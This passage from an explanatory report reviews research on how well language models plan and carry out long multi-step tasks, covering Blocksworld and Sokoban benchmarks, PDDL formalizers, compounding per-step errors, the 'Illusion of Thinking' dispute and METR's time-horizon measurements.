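
              A
C             B
A   B         C
```

A state is a complete description of the arrangement, such as "C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the hand is empty". The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one block from another, or stack one on another. Each of these four actions has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can perform it. Under the standard instructions, reproduced in *ARBOR* (2026), the hand can hold only one block at a time and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it.

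The goal requires B to be on C, but the hand has to take C off A first. If it stacked B on C immediately, A would be at the bottom of a tower that the hand would then have to take apart. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B.

In Blocksworld, three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, five blocks in 501 and ten in about 59 million. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of states in its largest problems, which have 100 blocks, at up to 10¹⁶⁵. That number exaggerates the difficulty of finding a plan, since any Blocksworld problem can be solved by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan can be much harder.

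These problems make good tests because a simple program can check the answers. It follows the plan one action at a time, rejects it if an action's preconditions aren't met, and checks whether the last state meets the goal. It accepts any valid plan, so researchers don't need a reference answer. They can generate new problems that no model has seen and add blocks to make them harder.

Tests that grade plans against an answer key can give misleading scores. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined a Google benchmark that accepts only one answer to some scheduling problems with several correct solutions. The benchmark's trip-planning answers count a travel day towards both cities, whereas GPT-5 counts it only towards the city of departure. GPT-5.4 scored 5% on the trip-planning problems and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%, a gap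 that may largely reflect how each model counts travel days.

### Scores on planning puzzles since 2022

PlanBench, a set of planning tests introduced in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems that use three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but disguises the words, so a model can't rely on what it has read about stacking blocks.

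Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024) that the best standard language model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 63% of the ordinary problems, while Llama 3 with 70 billion solved 34%. Size barely helped with the disguised problems, of which every standard model solved less than 5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones.

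However, o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed plans of at least 20 steps. When given impossible problems, it recognised only 27% of the time that they had no solution, and wrote a full plan 54% of the time. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

Later reasoning models did much better, including some of moderate size. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest Llama, did exceptionally well on the paper's own ordinary and disguised Blocksworld puzzles. The model typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a disguised puzzle.

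*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most demanding comparison of language models with conventional planners. It uses 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including deliveries, lifts, planetary rovers and Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. The language models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while the planners had 30 minutes on one processor core. The paper also uses disguised problems that replace every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

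| Model or planner | Problems solved, of 360 | Disguised problems solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

After the researchers disguised the names in all eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still recognise four of the domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved 134 of their problems with disguised names and 141 with meaningful ones, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

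These are successive releases, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for problems that require reasoning. Letting a model reason in writing can itself make a large difference. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 of 100 mazes with written reasoning switched off and 85 with it set to low. GPT-5.4-mini, presumably a smaller model, went from 8 to 49, so with low reasoning it solved about four times as many mazes as GPT-5.4 did with none.

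The amount of reasoning may also explain a puzzling gap on PlanBench. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Each run used 50 problems, and another language model graded the plans.

### When a long plan needs little search

A plan can be very long without requiring much foresight. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built Blocksworld problems in which every block needed for the goal tower starts in a different tower, and the bottom one is already on the table. If there are k goal blocks and block i has dᵢ blocks on top of it, the shortest plan has

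2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) + 2(k − 1)

actions. Removing each covering block takes two, and so does placing each goal block except the bottom one. For three goal blocks under four, two and no other blocks, that makes 16.

The hard part is working out which blocks are in which tower, because the prompt lists the connections in random order. Bohnet and colleagues point out that this is a version of the star-graph puzzle, which is much easier with written reasoning.

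Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the conventional planners began to fail or produce needlessly long plans at about 25. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of moves mattered more, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans for the simpler problems were always the shortest possible.

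Newer models still do poorly on puzzles that require more than a familiar routine. *MindTopo* (September 2026) tests reasoning and planning about spatial relations such as knots and enclosure. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning puzzles but only 18% of the hard ones.

### Losing count in a corridor

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all of that difficulty. Its puzzles are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction, and an answer is correct only if it contains exactly the right number of moves.

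The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, all released in 2025. Accuracy fell consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The paper describes this as a possible "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

Monti and colleagues conclude that miscounting was probably the main cause of the failures, since a small chance of losing count at each square compounds over a long corridor. The right plan is obvious, so this is closer to a failure of execution than of planning.

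Later tests on the same puzzles also give evidence against a general limit of 25 moves. La Malfa and colleagues used only the longest corridors, with lengths of 90 to 100. GPT-5-mini had solved about 13% of these in the original study. GPT-5 solved 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%.

Full Sokoban puzzles, with many boxes and real choices, are a better test of planning. Corrêa and colleagues included 45 of them, with up to 78 boxes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15, and the best conventional planner solved 22.

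### Handing the search to a solver

A language model can also describe the problem in a formal language and leave the planning to a conventional program, called a solver. Researchers call a model used this way a formalizer. The formal language is usually PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which "C is on A" becomes `(on C A)`.

Translation is a much smaller job than search. With n blocks, there are roughly n² facts of the form "X is on Y", but the number of possible combinations of those facts grows exponentially. A search may have to explore many of these combinations, while the formalizer only has to write down the facts that are true at the start and those the goal requires.

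*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which revises their earlier paper, compared the two approaches on 200 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. It tested Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. When these models planned for themselves, none solved more than 20% of problems with 30 blocks. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% even with 100 blocks. Qwen stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks and fell to 30% at 100, but rose to 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

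These scores measure translation more than planning. The solver ran out of time on the larger problems, so the researchers compared each translation with the correct one and counted an exact match as an accurate plan. For some of the largest problems, the combined system may never have produced a plan. The models also received the rules of Blocksworld already written in PDDL.

The poor results for direct planning don't apply to every model either. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems set by Corrêa and colleagues, some of them far larger. The studies used different models, and Corrêa and colleagues supplied the whole problem in PDDL, along with worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

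Formalizers also struggle when a short description expands into a long PDDL file. A warehouse manager might describe thousands of shelves in one sentence, but PDDL needs a separate line for every fact. When Jiang, Huang and colleagues wrote problems in this compressed style, even their best formalizers lost more than half their accuracy in some domains. The best models recovered when they wrote a short Python program to generate the PDDL.

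Whether the solver's plan counts as the model's own depends on the question. If the question is what an AI agent could accomplish, the plan should count, just as a shop manager who uses a spreadsheet still gets credit for the stock plan. It mostly shouldn't count if the question is whether larger models are better at planning, because the model represents the problem but the solver chooses the steps. A model that writes its own search program falls somewhere in between, because it has devised a method even though the computer carries it out.

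A solver helps only if the model describes the problem correctly. When Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a solver for the corridor puzzles, accuracy improved only modestly. Faulty PDDL syntax caused just seven failures in 320 attempts. In most failures, the solver correctly solved a corridor of the wrong length because the model had miscounted before writing the description.

Stronger planners may also gain less from using a solver. La Malfa and colleagues built a system in which language models write and repair PDDL for a solver. The system raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already at 97%. On the long Sokoban corridors, it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20%.

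### What size adds when the training is the same

Planning a trip is closer to what people might ask an agent to do. In the TravelPlanner test, an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. It succeeds only if the itinerary meets every requirement, including the user's budget and preferences as well as common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on this task. They first trained each model to imitate about 1,200 successful examples from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 new requests. They compared four ways of rewarding the models during reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 1,000 test requests that each version completed.

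| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Then reward for each requirement met, with bonuses for meeting them all | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Then reward only for meeting whole groups of requirements | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Then reward only for complete success | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
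| Then detailed rewards at first, and later only for complete success | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Within the same model family, larger models did better with every kind of training. With reinforcement learning, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the reward. The gain came mostly from meeting the user's explicit requirements. With the most detailed reward, the share of itineraries that met all of these requirements rose from 33% to 67%, while the share that followed every common-sense rule rose from 72% to 87%.

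Training mattered more than size within this range. Without training, even the 7-billion-parameter model almost always failed, while the smallest model completed about a third of the requests once trained. Kimi K2.5, a much larger general-purpose model from early 2026, completed fewer than 15%, but it had no special training for the task.

The best reward depended on the model's size. The two smaller models did best with detailed rewards at first and a stricter standard later, while the largest did best with detailed rewards throughout. Results differed by only a few points between rewards, so some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs. Although the detailed reward improved the largest model's trip planning, it reduced the model's average accuracy on unrelated factual questions from 42% to 37%.

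General-purpose models have since improved at travel planning, but they can miss needs a traveller hasn't mentioned. *TREK* (2026), a different travel test published in July, compared 15 agents. GPT-5.6 did best, with 46% of its itineraries fully workable, compared with 7% for the median agent. GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs in only 46% of the cases where they applied, but passed every other kind of check at least 87% of the time. Using more tokens didn't measurably help.

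### What a model has to see in training

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, controlled everything their models learned from by training them from random parameters on invented recipes for alchemy, farming and electronics. To make a Star Elixir, for example, a model needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, and each of those needs other ingredients. The model has to work back to something it can make from what it already has. Short tasks took 1 to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8 and long ones 9 or more.

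Writing out the recipes and missing ingredients before each action raised average success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks and by 46 percentage points on long tasks. Models that chose actions directly learned faster at first but did much worse on new long tasks.

Models trained only on short tasks had learned the individual steps but couldn't combine them. With eight attempts per task, they solved 93% of short tasks at least once, fewer than 1% of medium ones and no long ones. Adding 5% of the available medium examples to the training data raised success on medium tasks to 52%. For long tasks, success was 3% after training on all the short and medium examples, 11% with 5% of the long examples added, and 79% with half of them.

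Bad examples reduced success even more. When the training data contained only good ways of choosing actions, success averaged 79% across the three lengths. It fell to 26% with equal numbers of good and bad ways, and to 15% with twice as many bad ways as good.

Reinforcement learning could repair some of this damage. When the original data had equal numbers of good and bad methods, rewarding successful attempts raised average success from 26% to between 36% and 40%. In the worst case, practice on long tasks didn't help, because the model almost never succeeded and so had nothing to reinforce. Even in that case, token-by-token feedback from a better model raised average success to about 34%. When the original data was good, reinforcement learning changed almost nothing.

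Wu and colleagues found that in travel planning, as in the star-graph experiments, models had trouble discovering a long plan when their only feedback was whether the final result was right. Their 3-billion-parameter model completed 26% of requests after practising only on hard ones, compared with 50% after practising on a mixture.

Men and colleagues didn't test whether a larger network would need fewer long examples. In the travel experiment, the larger models learned more from the same requests, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters. So we still don't know how much model size improves written planning in frontier models.

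## Carrying out a plan over many steps

Larger language models can follow a given plan for more steps before they make a mistake, even when smaller models almost never fail at any one step in isolation. Rare errors add up over a long task. An agent that places each coffee order correctly 99% of the time has an 88% chance of getting through the year's thirteen orders without a mistake. If it also updates the stock record every day, just as reliably, it has 378 steps to get right and a 2% chance of making no mistakes all year.

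### How rare errors limit long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. The 50% horizon, H, is the number of steps at which that chance falls to one half. Setting pᴴ = 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the number of steps the agent can complete 80% of the time.

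| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a single-step test but makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that slowing progress on short tests can therefore hide rapid progress on long tasks. Small gains have this effect only when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 60% per step extends the horizon from 1 step to about 1.4.

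The formula underestimates the chance of success when errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in half of all shops and is 98% accurate per step in the other half, perhaps because their stock codes are confusing. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but its chance of completing 200 steps in a randomly chosen shop is 51%, compared with 13% if its errors were spread evenly.

Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which makes agents' results hard to interpret. If an agent's failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. But in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task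 hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same pattern. Success rates on tasks of different lengths therefore can't show whether an agent becomes more or less reliable partway through.

The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent with 99% accuracy caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors before they did any harm, its horizon would rise from 69 steps to 693. But models don't do this dependably. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are less able to find on their own.

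### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests execution alone by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a list in the prompt of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. The plan is the series of words the model receives, one per turn. At each turn, the model looks up the word's value and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

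The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models first answered without written reasoning. All but the two models with 4 billion parameters were nearly perfect on the first word. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so accuracy must have fallen along the way.

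Within both families, larger models completed more turns before failing, and the gains did not appear to shrink as size increased. The same was true when the models reasoned in writing and received ten words per turn. This is good evidence that parameter count improves execution, because the larger models did not have to devise a harder plan or remember more facts than the smaller ones.

The models seem to have trouble keeping track of the total while doing something else. They were almost perfect when they only had to look up values or only add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each value.

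A single figure for accuracy per step can hide differences between the tasks within a step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, without written reasoning. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its error rate on duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second, partly because only the second half contained records repeated from 150 or 300 steps earlier. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters made fewer errors on duplicates.

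### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

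When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost none. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased, even in the largest models.

The researchers call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation, and larger models are generally better at continuing patterns.

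Earlier errors no longer lowered accuracy when Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewarded correct answers over likely ones, or because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

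Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, still made more mistakes when their history contained errors, even when asked to think step by step, although it was hard to plant errors realistically in their written reasoning. Telling models to check their previous answers had mixed results. The Gemma models improved at first but ran out of space sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

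Other tasks suggest that earlier wrong answers can still mislead reasoning models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on coding problems. Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, so a modest amount of reasoning may not prevent the problem. The planted answers were for the same question the model then had to answer, which made them easier to copy than an old running total. Training smaller models on conversations with planted errors improved their performance by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

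An agent's mistakes can have lasting effects that deleting them from its history won't undo. If the coffee agent has ordered 400 sacks instead of 40, erasing the order from its records won't stop the delivery. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model was given 319 half-finished tasks, such as filling in a weekly plan, in which another agent had entered a wrong value.

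When a note truthfully described the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the score fell from 50% to 44%. Truthfulness may not explain the whole difference, because the note came from the user while the false record appeared to be the agent's own action.

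### How many steps models can complete

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once, asked only for the final total, and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, failed at four words. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. In these 2025 tests, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

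If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one per 1,900. Both would have been more than 99.9% accurate per step, yet GPT-5 could handle lists five times as long. These models differ in more than size, and adding up a list is easier to do in parallel than most long tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, chose a task without that shortcut. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, calculate MD5 hashes. MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit code through 64 rounds of arithmetic, and one wrong digit anywhere makes the result wrong. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one round to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct.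 Another 71 runs produced no code, although some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

The model almost always failed when the software removed its earlier reasoning from the conversation. The Qwen3 models in the running-total experiment did well without their earlier reasoning, so how much of it a model needs seems to depend on the model or the task.

Even when a model reasons in writing, it can make more mistakes on the same steps if the task is longer. Zhao gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, and let it reason in writing. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. In a second experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b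 showed an even larger gap between tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

The longer list of numbers in the prompt was the largest cause in both models, although for Qwen3 it added only 144 tokens. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Using the formula to extrapolate from accuracy on short tasks can therefore overestimate how far a model will get.

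More recent models still have trouble with long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes long execution as a central bottleneck even for the best models it tested, including GPT-6 Astra, though its tasks also require planning. Its results suggest that models can also reduce errors by taking fewer steps. GPT-6 Astra solved one group of tasks in a median of 37 steps, compared with 67 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 99% accuracy per step, that difference alone would raise the chance of a flawless run from 51% to 69%.

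### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many people took as proof that AI models can't really reason. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

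"The Illusion of Thinking" found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of moderate size, but that both failed almost every time on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. The paper concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

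*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the tests had failed to separate reasoning from typing out long answers. Some models' answers stopped early, with a note that this was to keep them short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of passengers.

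That last point was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version. The program is weaker evidence. It shows that the models knew a method, but they could have remembered it, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online. Lawsen also ran few trials and acknowledged that the models had failed well before they reached their output limits.

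The revised paper gives further evidence against output limits as the main cause. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 100. But they failed at about the same point when the researchers put a correct algorithm in the prompt, so working out what to do can't have been the main obstacle either.

Sinha and colleagues therefore interpret these failures as errors of execution. As in Song and Cai's tasks, a sudden collapse needn't mean a sudden loss of ability. A model that made each move with 99.5% accuracy would solve 73% of six-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles. But a constant error rate can't explain everything. It would put the first mistake at about the same move whatever the number of disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50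 with 12. Zhao's later finding that the same steps become harder within a longer task fits this result better than a constant error rate does.

The disagreement is partly about the definition of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include following a procedure accurately, while Sinha and colleagues treat that as a separate ability. Under either definition, the models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a long procedure by themselves.

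The river-crossing puzzle is better evidence that models have trouble planning. Actors and their talent agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first mistake as early as the fourth move.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across a river in a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but often failed with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The smaller puzzles allow far fewer safe moves, so the hard part is choosing them. On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks when it had to produce only a few moves at a time, so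 the length of the answer did not fully explain its failures there either.

Checking every move made a much greater difference. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a single mistake. Their system used a fresh call to a model for each move and showed it only what it needed for that move. It kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently correct with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the system picks the right move with probability

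1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per vote, requiring a three-vote lead gives a 34% chance of completing 1,048,575 moves without an error, and requiring a four-vote lead gives a 99% chance. Fairly small models without written reasoning were good enough, so voting removed the need for a larger model on this task. However, someone must divide the task into steps beforehand, and the method works only if the right answer to each step is also the most common one. In the running-total experiment, majority voting barely helped Gemma 3, perhaps because the model's input contained the same earlier mistakes for every vote.

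## The length of tasks AI agents complete, and how much of the growth is due to scale

In March 2025, the best AI agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, that length had grown to as much as 27 hours. This trend, measured by METR, doesn't show how much of the growth came from larger networks, because each new model also differed from the last in many other ways. The best clues suggest that reinforcement learning and written reasoning caused a large share of the growth, at least in 2024 and early 2025.

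### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeed at it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), it assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and collected more than 800 timed attempts by people with relevant skills, totalling 2,529 hours. It then gave the tasks to 13 AI models and scored the results automatically.

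For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the task's length in human time and H is the model's time horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In the original study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. The table applies that curve to five of METR's tasks, for a model with a one-hour horizon.

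| Task | Skilled person's time | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out a certain type of file from four names | 3 seconds | 99.8% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Fix the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 84% |
| Write a data-conversion script, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours | 14% |

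METR's horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. METR counts a task that takes a person an hour as an hour's work, whether the model finishes it in two minutes or takes all afternoon.

The figure also depends on which people METR times. It times people who know the field but not the particular project. On real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 100 minutes to six hours.

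### From one hour to 27

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks. The table shows some of the results. Its last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
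| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The revised estimates give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months.

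The same update estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. By early 2026, the best models passed nearly every task in the older set. When a model rarely fails, it is hard to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Mostly because of these changes, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

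### How much the human timings matter

METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead allowed for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be 12 hours or 62. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since those who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

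The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would underestimate the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The true growth would then be faster than reported, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this bias.

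A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably came from crossing this range, which doesn't explain the growth since then.

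### Judgement and everyday work

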